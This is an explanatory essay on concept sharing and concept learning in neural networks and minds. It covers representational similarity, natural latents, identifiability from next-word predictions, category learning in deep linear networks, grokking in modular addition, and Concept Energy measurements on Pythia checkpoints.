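Network B has a third unit, so we can't compare its points with A's directly. But each distance between its points is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1. Network C has two units, like A, but it puts the whale nearer to the trout than to the cow. The correlation between its distances and A's is only 0.5.

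Laakso and Cottrell applied this to small networks that sorted colours by name. The networks received the colours in different numerical codes and had different numbers of units, yet the distances between their representations of the colours were similar. Churchland took this as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Neuroscientists now use much the same procedure, called representational similarity analysis. As *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, a table of distances leaves out what each neuron does, so researchers can compare one animal with another, or a brain with a network.

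The method relies on the outside world to match points between networks. To compare the distance from trout to whale in two networks, a researcher has to know which point in each network stands for the trout. She knows this because she showed both networks the same picture. Without the pictures, she could match A's trout with C's cow and A's cow with C's trout, and the two triangles would still fit perfectly. This is the same problem as with "Moby" and "Gail", and the shared pictures solve it by grounding the points.

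### Is similarity enough?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similar concepts can't replace shared ones. We expect a theory of meaning to specify when a sentence is true. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. We also explain people's actions by assuming that the same concept occurs in their beliefs and desires. A woman who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with an imitation, however similar it is.

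They trace these failures to one difference between similarity and identity. Similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and it can matter which. A whale resembles a trout in shape and a cow in how it feeds its young. If networks A and C differ because A compares animals by how they feed their young and C compares them by shape, we can't tell that from the figure of 0.5.

This seems right as an argument against replacing identity with similarity everywhere. It has less force against comparing two systems for a particular purpose, because the person comparing them can choose the respect that matters. She would still have to look beyond the overall score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from such scores, since two systems can have similar distances while relying on different features. For instance,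 if every sea animal in a set of pictures has a blue background, one network could sort the pictures by shape and another by colour, and their distances might still agree closely.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's objections directly concerns separating concepts from beliefs. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this objection, which they called the collateral information problem. The problem arises because people with different histories know different things about the same objects. Someone who has watched a stranded whale die may associate whales with beaches and pity, which will put her point for "whale" somewhere unusual. Most of us would say that she has the ordinary concept and an unusual memory. But the distances between points reflect both the concept and the memory. Similarly, in network C, the whale may lie near the trout because of what the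 network means by "whale" or because of what it believes about whales.

### Loaded dice and haunted dice

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observable data. Alice and Bob explain the data with different latent variables, which are quantities that neither of them observes. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

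Their answer requires the data to come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ must meet two conditions. The first, mediation, is that Λ explains all the dependence between the parts, so that anyone who knew Λ would learn nothing about one part from seeing the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out Λ:

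Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature from any small region of the gas, and once we know it, learning the exact state of one region gives us almost no further information about the exact state of another region some distance away.

They also use a die of unknown bias, and a simplified version of that example shows how the theorem works. Suppose Alice throws a die 1,000 times. She believes it is either fair or loaded to show a six half the time. X₁ is the first 500 throws and X₂ is the rest. A fair die will give about 83 sixes in 500 throws and almost never more than 115, whereas a loaded one will give about 250 and almost never fewer than 210. So either half is enough to tell whether the die is loaded. Once Alice knows that, the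 first half doesn't help her any further in predicting the second. Whether the die is loaded is therefore a natural latent, apart from a tiny chance of error.

Bob has never heard of loaded dice. He thinks that spirits haunt some dice and make them show a six half the time, and he expects haunted dice to be as common as Alice expects loaded ones to be. He and Alice make the same predictions about the throws, so the theorem implies that Bob's variable determines whether Alice would call the die loaded. If it didn't, 250 sixes in the first half of the throws would make Bob expect more sixes in the second half, even after he had taken his variable into account. But his variable, like Alice's, has to explain all the dependence between the halves, so this can't happen. Even if Bob's theory distinguishes seven spirits, each of which makes a die show a six half the time, Alice's variable is still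 a function of his.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee translation. Bob can use the first 500 throws themselves as his variable, because once you know those throws, the other half adds no information about them. Alice's variable can be a function of his only if she can work it out from the first 500 throws alone. Bob could also use the last 500, so she must be able to work it out from those alone too.

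Many variables fail this test. If a die can be loaded to any degree, its exact chance of showing a six explains all the dependence between the halves, but when that chance is near 0.3, 500 throws leave an uncertainty of about 0.02. A rounded value does better, as a commenter on *$500 bounty problem* noted about a coin, though some cases still fall close to a boundary between rounded values. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything, and ask how well one batch of 1,000 flips predicts which side came up more often in another batch. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit for a complete guess. Their theorem allows for small errors of this kind in either condition.

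A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be recovered from each part and accounts for everything the parts have in common.

A looser definition is easier to test on data. It allows Λ to contain random noise, and requires only that, once we know one part, the other adds no information about Λ. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved with the help of language models that whenever two parts have an approximate latent of this looser kind, they also have one that can be calculated from the data, with total errors at most 1,771 times as large. The proof was checked in Lean, a proof-checking program, and other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96. Even a factor of 96 could turn an error of 0.01 bits into nearly a whole bit, so a smaller factor would make the result more useful. Numerical tests suggest that the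 true factor is around 2.

The theorem guarantees less than a shared concept in the ordinary sense. "Loaded" and "haunted" pick out the same dice, just as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals, but few people would say that they mean the same thing. An atomist could say that Alice and Bob both have a concept of whatever makes these dice show sixes, but someone who thinks that a concept is its conceptual role would say that their concepts differ, because Bob might conclude that the dice need an exorcist and Alice would not. The translation may also be hard to compute, since one variable can be a function of another without being easy to calculate from it, as with force and position in the orbit networks.

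### What if the predictions are only nearly the same?

Alice and Bob gave exactly the same probabilities to every sequence of throws, which no two people or networks do in practice. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that nearly the same predictions lead to nearly the same natural latents, but their *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

Suppose someone sends a random message of a million bits down a line. If the line works, the output is identical to the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the line being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to its working. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, because it explains why the input and output match and she can read it from either. Bob expects the input and output to be unrelated, so his natural latent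 is empty. Both latents meet the conditions with an error of around a billionth of a bit.

Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is roughly how much evidence it would take to convince one of them of the other's view. Yet their latents differ by a million bits.

One reply is that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense because, as a commenter pointed out, they have very different beliefs. Fifty bits of evidence is enough to overturn odds of about a quadrillion to one, and it seems small here only because the message is so long. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but anyone who wants to use the theorem then needs a different measure of closeness and a proof that closeness in that sense is enough.

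Another reply is to require that a latent stay natural when we change the weights of the hypotheses in a mixture. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, such a latent is also natural under each hypothesis separately. Neither Alice's variable nor Bob's meets this requirement, since hers isn't natural if the line is broken and his isn't natural if it works. A general method of building latents, which randomly redraws each part of the data given the rest, does better in this example. With latents built this way, what each value of Alice's latent implies about the message differs from what Bob's implies by only about 100 bits on average. The article proves a limit on such differences for any two sets of predictions, but the limit is loose and gets looser as the number of parts grows.

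*A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* describes a way for people to share a concept that doesn't involve comparing probabilities. In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings what the customer expected. Pointing alone can't explain this, because the customer was also pointing at a glass, a liquid and something blue. In the article's model, both people look for the shortest description of all the drinks in the bar, and split it into a part common to all drinks of one kind and a part for the details of each glass. If the common part meets conditions like the two above, a short program can convert the customer's version into the bartender's. This may answer the qua problem, but it assumes that both people have seen the same drinks and already divide the scene into the same individual drinks. Also, no computer can find the shortest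 descriptions in general.

### What follows from identical next-word predictions

A similar theorem applies to language models. The last layer of a model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and the model also has a vector g(y) for each token y that might come next. It computes the probability of a token by multiplying the two vectors together, number by number, and adding up the products:

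P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum covers every token y′. Comparing two tokens, such as "mammal" and "fish", removes the sum:

log P(mammal | x) − log P(fish | x) = f(x)·(g(mammal) − g(fish))

If f(x) consists of 4,000 numbers, then 4,000 independent equations of this kind are enough to solve for it. Now suppose that another model with vectors of the same length gives exactly the same probabilities. The left-hand sides are then the same for both models, so each model's vector is the solution to equations with the same left-hand sides. It follows that

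f′(x) = A f(x)

where the matrix A is the same for every text x. The condition is that the vectors for different tokens vary enough to supply the independent equations. In 2024 Emanuele Marconato and colleagues worked out what remains true without this condition. They also showed that, under suitable assumptions, certain regularities hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. An example is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

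A linear map of this kind preserves whatever a linear probe can read. If a probe can find the concept of a whale in one model's last layer, a probe with adjusted weights will find it equally well in the other's. But the map can change distances. Suppose we triple the activations of network A's second unit and divide its outgoing weights by three. The network's outputs stay the same, but the cow moves to (4, 9) and the three distances become 4, 9 and 9.85. Their correlation with the original distances is only 0.13, so by this measure the new network is less similar to A than network C is.

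Allowing any linear map, by contrast, makes a good fit too easy to find. With two units and three animals, a linear map plus a shift can turn almost any triangle into any other, including A's into C's. A good fit under such maps shows nothing unless the comparison includes many more items than units.

As with natural latents, the result no longer holds if the models' predictions differ slightly. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can have almost identical output probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. This can happen with very unlikely tokens. If one model gives "trout" a probability of one in a million after some text and another gives it one in a billion, the difference changes their average error by less than 0.00001. But the equations above use the logarithms of these probabilities, which are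 far apart, so the vectors may have to be far apart too.

Nielsen and colleagues saw the same thing in networks trained to classify small photographs, some of which performed about equally well despite having dissimilar representations. They also defined a stricter measure of distance between output probabilities, and models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure. These experiments did not use language models, and the theorem about language models covers only the last layer. Two models with identical outputs could compute them quite differently in the middle layers, where researchers look for facts and most features.

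### Do trained models become alike?

Networks may end up with similar representations even though no theorem requires it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they compared its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model and counted the matches. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

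The agreement was still modest. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.01 is expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

Evidence from 2025 was stronger for models that all work with text. Rishi Jha and colleagues studied networks that turn a passage into a single vector. They trained a translator to convert one network's vectors into another's without telling it which vectors belonged to the same passage. The translated vectors often came close to the right ones, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.92. The structure of these vectors was evidently irregular enough for the translator to find the right match, although in principle a structure can fit the wrong things, as with the triangles of networks A and C. But the networks had all learned from text that people wrote about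 the same world, so this doesn't show that structure would be enough for systems with less in common.

Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that convergence can be perfect in deep linear networks, which are simpler than any language model because they only multiply and add. Any two such networks trained by the usual step-by-step method end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from a rotation, even if they differ in size and training data. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, so the training method must select the ones that do. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail.

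Two criticisms from 2026 concern the measurements. Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity scores rise with network size, even when the networks have nothing in common. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that the overall layout of representations was converging, but vision and language models still agreed about which items were near neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement dropped considerably when they used millions of items instead of about a thousand. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a whale may be the only dolphin, which two models can agree on without having much in common, whereas among millions they have to agree on which of thousands of whales are most alike. Koepke and colleagues also report that newer language models do not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

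Researchers have not agreed on how to measure similarity either. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing methods and calls for a set of core principles, because there is no agreed account of what makes two neural systems alike.

Models may agree because of their data rather than the structure of reality. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, choosing mostly things that interested them and were large enough to see. A network trained on the readings of a particle detector might have little in common with either kind of model. A shared human source is good enough for comparing models with people, and may be an advantage. But the agreement that remains after the criticisms is mostly coarse. Ruth and Omar would both put a whale next to a dolphin, and so would a model trained only on text from before Linnaeus, so such agreement shows little about whether two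 systems have the same theory.

### When the theories predict different things

The theorems about natural latents and next-word predictions assume that two systems agree in their predictions. They apply to theories like Alice's and Bob's, which differ only in how they explain the throws. Most disagreements that interest an auditor, however, involve different predictions. For example, a model trained on books from before 1758 and one trained on modern encyclopaedias give different probabilities to "fish" and "mammal", so the theorem about identical outputs doesn't apply to them as a whole.

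It may still apply in part. The argument about next-word predictions works for one text at a time, so if two models gave identical probabilities after every text about harpoons, their last-layer vectors for those texts would correspond, even if their predictions about gills differed. Wentworth and Lorell also require Alice and Bob to agree only about the two chosen parts of the data.

Suppose that Ruth and Omar have the same expectations about which heads go with which tails, and that both can tell the kind of animal from either end. If the kind of animal also accounts for all the dependence between heads and tails, it is a natural latent for both of them. Each can then translate the other's "whale", even if they disagree about what a dissection would show. Similarly, Alice and Bob could still translate between "loaded" and "haunted" if they disagreed about whether the die contains a lead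 weight.

This is probably the best mathematical argument that people with different theories can share a concept, though the agreement would have to be exact, or close in some sense that the theorems cover. It doesn't let us measure the concept separately from the theories, because to apply the theorem to Ruth and Omar, we have to find out what each of them expects of heads and tails, and those expectations are beliefs about whales.

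## How can a network learn categories and generalisations at the same time?

Ruth and Omar can translate each other's "whale" only because each has already learned to sort animals into categories. How they learned this is less obvious. To learn that birds have feathers, a learner seems to need the category of birds first. But to group robins with penguins but not with bats, the learner seems to need to know already that feathers matter more than flying. So it seems that neither could be learned first.

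Developmental psychologists have usually said that children learn categories as part of a theory. Researchers who work with small neural networks have a different answer, which they can write as equations.

### Concepts inside intuitive theories

In the 1970s many psychologists thought that a concept was a prototype, a summary of typical features that people build up by averaging the examples they meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* points out that this doesn't explain why people form some concepts and not others. Any set of features could go into a prototype, yet people readily form a concept of otters and have no use for a concept of things that are either electrons or clown wigs. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that a learner's theories show which features matter. For example, people don't just list a sports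 car's features, but think that its big engine explains its loud noise and that its speed helps to explain its high price.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist who studied how such theories change in childhood, found that children's understanding of the body changes a great deal between the ages of four and eleven. The youngest treat eating and breathing mainly as things people do, and explain them by what people want or are used to doing. Carey concluded that "concepts must be identified by the roles they play in theories."

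That claim is much stronger than saying that concepts occur in theories, which hardly anyone denies. It also leaves the puzzle unsolved. If a child needs a theory to form the concept of a bird, the child must get that theory from somewhere, but having a theory of birds seems to require the concept.

### Carey's bootstrapping and Fodor's objection

Carey's solution is a process she calls bootstrapping, and her main example is how children learn to count. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* and *How to grow a self* both outline it:

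1. A child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".
2. Between about 24 and 30 months, she learns what "one" means. If someone asks her for one fish, she hands over one. If they ask for any other number, she hands over several.
3. She learns the next few words, up to "four", by connecting them with small collections whose size she can see at a glance.
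4. She notices that each word in the list goes with one more thing than the word before, and infers that this is true of the rest of the list.

Before the last step, "seven" is just a sound that comes after "six", but afterwards it means one more than six. The child acquires the concept of seven and a general belief about numbers together, because the belief gives the word its meaning. This is close to Lewis's account of theoretical terms, except that the child learns the new words first and the theory later.

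Jerry Fodor objected that nobody could learn a new concept this way. He thought learning a concept means guessing what a word applies to and testing the guess. To guess that "seven" applies to collections with one more thing than six, a child must already be able to think *one more than six*. She has learned a word for something she could already think. Fodor inferred that the most basic concepts can't be learned.

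The argument still has influence. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* points out that a well-known program for learning handwritten characters starts with built-in simple strokes and learns only how to combine them. One can accept this and still think bootstrapping achieves something. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* describes learners who store each concept they build and reuse it in more complex ones. Such learners can reach concepts they would never have found by searching from scratch, even if they could have expressed them in principle.

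Fodor's argument depends on his assumption that learning consists of testing guesses. A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights and never needs to state a guess. Fodor could reply that the network's design limits what it can compute, so every concept it learns was available from the start. But if "available" only means that training could produce the concept, then anything that any learner learns was available from the start, and it doesn't follow that the concept was innate.

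### The same behaviour without a stated theory

Rogers and McClelland (2000), in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, tested whether a simple network would show the behaviour that had led psychologists to credit children with theories. The network's input was one of 21 plants and animals and one of four contexts ("is a", "is", "can" or "has"), and its output was a list of properties. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it had to activate "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". A layer in between gave each item its own pattern of activations. These patterns were similar at first. During training, the patterns for plants separated from those for animals, and finer groups formed later.

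Children sometimes report things they cannot have seen. In an earlier study, a three-year-old looked at a picture of an echidna, a spiny mammal, and said that it could go down a hill by itself because it had feet. When the experimenter asked the child to point to the feet, the child said, "I can't see them." The child seems to have relied on a theory about animals rather than on the picture. Rogers and McClelland's network made a similar mistake about pine trees, which have needles and which the researchers had classed as having no leaves. After 150 corrections, the network still strongly activated "leaves" for the pine. Most of the other plants had leaves, and the pine's pattern was still too similar to theirs for the correction to last. The mistake disappeared once the patterns became less similar.

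Children also treat different properties as important for different kinds of thing. When researchers told children that a toy alligator liked to eat a strange object, the children guessed that it would like to eat others of the same colour. When told that it liked to play with the object, they chose others of the same shape. In the network's training data, size distinguished trees from flowers, while brightness distinguished birds from fish. Rogers and McClelland gave the network four new objects that varied in size and brightness. If the objects had roots, the network grouped them by size, and if they had skin, it grouped them by brightness.

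The network learned which items belong together and which properties matter for each group, although nobody had given it a theory of plants or animals. Rogers and McClelland conclude that whether its weights count as an implicit theory is "a question of semantics".

That seems hasty, because although the network's weights support connected, general predictions, as a theory does, the network learned only that feathers and flying go together. Nothing in its training data showed that feathers help a bird to fly. Children who say that a dog altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog seem to have some idea of what makes an animal a dog. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children don't need a theory to start forming categories, but weaker evidence that they never acquire one.

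### How a category and its properties strengthen each other

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain mathematically why networks behave like this. They studied a deep linear network with two sets of weights:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x identifies the input item, the weights W₁ turn it into a pattern in a middle layer, and the weights W₂ turn that pattern into predicted properties, ŷ. A network with a single set of weights could make exactly the same predictions, but it would learn them differently.

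As a small example of the theory, suppose the network has to learn three properties of four animals, where 1 means the animal has the property.

| | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has feathers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has gills | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode consists of a pattern v over the items, a pattern u over the properties, and a strength s. This table has two modes.

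| Mode | Pattern over canary, robin, salmon, cod | Pattern over moves, feathers, gills | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the animals share | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.82, 0.41, 0.41 | 2.45 |
| Birds versus fish | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 |

Each mode's contribution to a prediction is its strength multiplied by its number for the item and its number for the property. For a canary's feathers, the first mode contributes 2.45 × 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.5, and the second contributes 1.41 × 0.5 × 0.71, also about 0.5, so the total is 1. For a salmon's feathers, the first contribution is still about 0.5 but the second is −0.5, so the total is 0.

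The second mode contains both halves of the puzzle. Its pattern over items puts the birds on one side and the fish on the other, and its pattern over properties picks out feathers and gills as the properties that distinguish them. Let c be the strength with which W₁ has learned the pattern over items, and d the strength with which W₂ has learned the pattern over properties. Under some simplifying assumptions, the usual method of training changes them as follows:

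τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where t is time and τ is a constant that depends on how large the training steps are. The factor s − cd is the part of the mode that the network has yet to learn. The rate at which c grows is proportional to d, and the rate at which d grows is proportional to c. Neither has to come first. The random weights at the start of training contain a faint trace of both, and each makes the other grow faster.

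If c and d start out small and equal, the strength of the whole mode, a = cd, obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

and the solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value a₀ and rises to s:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. The time a mode takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger modes earlier. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the example develops like this:

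| Time | First mode learned | Second mode learned | Prediction that a canary has feathers | Prediction that a salmon has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 100% | 77% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Around time 2, the network has mostly learned what animals in general are like but has hardly begun to distinguish birds from fish, so it predicts to some degree that salmon have feathers, even though no example showed this. The error, like the one about the pine's leaves, comes from learning the broad category first. Saxe and colleagues prove that such errors never occur in a network with only one set of weights, where all the modes develop at nearly the same pace.

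They also show that when items form a hierarchy, broader distinctions have stronger modes. A network therefore learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, then canaries from robins. Psychologists have long argued that infants' concepts develop in the same order.

### Which categories a network can learn

Data about the world contain many accidental groupings, and Saxe and colleagues worked out when a network can find a real one among them. Suppose there are N_o objects and N_f properties altogether, and a category consists of K_o objects that tend to share K_f properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability p in members of the category, and everything else occurs with probability q. The coherence of the category is

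C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties, and a member of the category has each of its typical properties with a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.1 elsewhere. The term in square brackets is then 1. A category of 40 objects that share 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 objects, the coherence falls to about 0.95, and the network can't distinguish the category from noise.

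This gives a mathematical version of what Murphy and Medin wanted from theories, since it separates categories worth having from arbitrary collections. But it counts which properties occur together and doesn't explain why they do. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't infer causes or represent who did what to whom.

The solution has another gap, because the researchers supplied the list of properties, and "has feathers" had its own output unit before training began. The network learned the category of birds, but it did not have to learn to recognise feathers. In Lewis's terms, "feathers" was an old word. Fodor could fairly say that the network built its new concept from concepts it already had. A language model starts with a list of tokens, but nobody gives it a list of the properties of birds.

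### Learning to add on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic have to find the properties of numbers for themselves. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

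After training, the network used the following method. It first represented each number a as a position on a circle:

cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

For k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order. For larger k, each step from one number to the next covers k times as much of the circle. This network mainly used five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combined the positions of the two numbers by a rule from trigonometry:

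cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine, and together the two rules rotate the first number's position by the second number's angle. Finally, the network gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the five circles. The score is highest when c is the right answer. On any one circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 of the maximum, which makes mistakes easy. But an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on the others, so adding up the scores widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

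When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the others slightly improved its performance.

The representation of numbers on circles looks like a concept, or at least a part of one, and the rotation procedure is a generalisation that covers every sum. To follow how they developed, the researchers measured how well the network did at each point in training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found three stages:

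- In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the sums. It got them right without using the five frequencies, and failed on new sums.
- Up to about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the circles even for sums it had memorised. Its results on new sums remained poor.
- By about pass 14,000, it had discarded most of what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

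Researchers call such a late and sudden improvement grokking. Here it came after the network had built the general method. The last two stages depended on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours one compact method over thousands of separate memories.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how the method forms, using a network with two layers of weights and addition modulo 23. At the start of training, the random weights of every unit contained a little of each frequency. One frequency then came to dominate in each unit, usually the one that began with the largest waves and the best match between incoming and outgoing weights. By the end, the weights into and out of each unit followed waves of a single frequency.

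That match works much like c and d in the linear network. The incoming weights determine how a unit represents numbers, and the outgoing weights determine how that representation contributes to the answer. The better a unit's incoming and outgoing weights match, the faster a frequency grows in that unit, and training also adjusts the weights until they match. So the representation and the procedure that uses it develop together.

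He and colleagues' results also make the distinction between memorising and generalising less sharp. In one run, they held back a quarter of the sums, and the periodic patterns were already growing while the network memorised the rest. The network had an impure version of the general method while it still failed on sums that were really new.

### Does learning them together make them inseparable?

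These small networks learn a concept separately from some beliefs but not from others. Saxe and colleagues' network distinguishes animals from plants before it has learned much about birds, so a network can learn a broad category before most of the related theory. But it never groups the birds together without also linking them to feathers, because the two sides of a mode grow at the same time. Beliefs can also come first, as in the arithmetic network, which learned thousands of individual sums before it relied on circles to produce them.

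A system can also learn a generalisation after it has the concept. Rogers and McClelland taught their trained network that a maple can "queem", an invented ability, and let training change only the weights leading to the new property. The network extended the property to other plants. Its representation of a maple could not change under this restriction, which ordinary training does not impose.

None of this settles whether concepts and theories are separable in identity. A child may learn the word "whale" and the belief that whales are enormous from the same page of a picture book. Later she hears about the dwarf sperm whale, which is smaller than some dolphins, and gives up the belief. Although she learned the two together, it still seems natural to say that she kept the concept.

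The bird example allows both views. Its middle layer represents each animal by two numbers, one for each mode. At time 2, the canary is at (0.73, 0.24) and the salmon at (0.73, −0.24). By the end, they are at (0.78, 0.59) and (0.78, −0.59). If Carey is right that a concept is its role in a theory, the network's concept of a canary has changed, because the canary is now much further from the fish and the network makes different inferences about it. But the input unit for "canary" has stayed the same. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, propose that concepts are atomic representations with links to several kinds of structure. On their view, the input unit is a better candidate for the concept, and training has only changed its links. Both sides can accept the equations, which describe every step of the process.

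Networks can also reach the same beliefs with different internal patterns. Rogers and McClelland trained one network mostly on what things can do and another mostly on what they look like. Both eventually gave all the right answers, but they grouped the items differently. Changing the type of network has a similar effect in modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

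Someone who identifies a concept with a pattern of activations would have to say that these networks have different concepts of the number seven. A holist who compares only beliefs would say the networks share the concept, since they accept all the same sums. An atomist could agree with the holist, because both patterns stand for seven.

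## In what order does a language model acquire concepts and facts?

A few equations describe the whole of training for a network that only has to tell canaries from cod. Language models are too complicated for that, so researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Many use Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints of each model. Training lasted 143,000 steps. In each step, the model processed about 2 million tokens and then its weights were adjusted once.

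Checkpoints can give three different dates for the same concept: when a probe can first read it from the activations, when the loss is most sensitive to the directions that carry it (so training is pushing hardest on them), and when the model's output starts to reflect it.

### Measuring the pressure from training

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, introduced a measure of this pressure, which they call Concept Energy. It is based on the gradient, g, a vector that shows how the loss on one prediction would change if someone nudged the activations in each direction. A probe supplies the concept subspace, and U is a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. The share of the loss sensitivity that falls inside the subspace is

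π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where both sums run over many predictions. If the subspace has k of the layer's d dimensions, a random subspace of the same size would capture k/d of the sensitivity on average. The next step compares the two:

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

OE is 0 when the concept subspace captures no more than a random one would, and it rises by 1 each time the share doubles. However, a probe may partly have learned to recognise individual words instead of the concept. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues trained a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label, and subtracted its result:

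Concept Energy = OE(concept) − OE(control)

Both probes use the same number of dimensions, so a Concept Energy of 1 means that the concept subspace captures twice as much of the sensitivity as the control subspace. Measured values were often lower. For parts of speech in Pythia-410M, the typical value after the first few dozen steps was 0.38, which means that the concept subspace captured about 1.3 times as much as the control.

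The study covered two models, with about 410 million and 1 billion weights, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, each with roughly twice as many steps as the last. Of the 12 tasks, five were lexical, such as how common a token is and how likely it is after the preceding one. Four were syntactic, including a word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words. The three semantic tasks were to classify names as those of people, organisations or places, and to sort nouns and verbs into broad categories such as artefacts or motion.

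For each task, Wang and colleagues compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when the concept's readability rose most steeply. In the smaller model, the peak came first in 11 of the 12 tasks and roughly coincided with the steepest rise in the other, parts of speech. In the larger model, the peak came first in nine tasks, coincided with the rise in two, and came slightly later for parts of speech.

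One would expect this if training pressure builds a representation that a probe can read soon afterwards. But the result depends heavily on using the first peak. About 45% of the curves, one for each task and layer, had more than one peak, and choosing the earliest makes the pressure look early. Wang and colleagues also tried two other definitions.

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: before / with / after the gain in readability | Pythia-1B: before / with / after |
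|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total has accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Under the last definition, the pressure came first in only a third of the tasks. So the pressure often starts before a concept becomes readable, but much of it comes during or after the gain.

The later peaks bear on whether a model learns concepts separately from facts. If a model acquired a concept once and then only learned facts with it, Concept Energy should peak once and then decline. Parts of speech fit this pattern in every layer of both models. For token frequency, however, Concept Energy often fell and rose again long after a probe could read the frequency well. Training may have been refining the concept or changing something else that uses the same directions.

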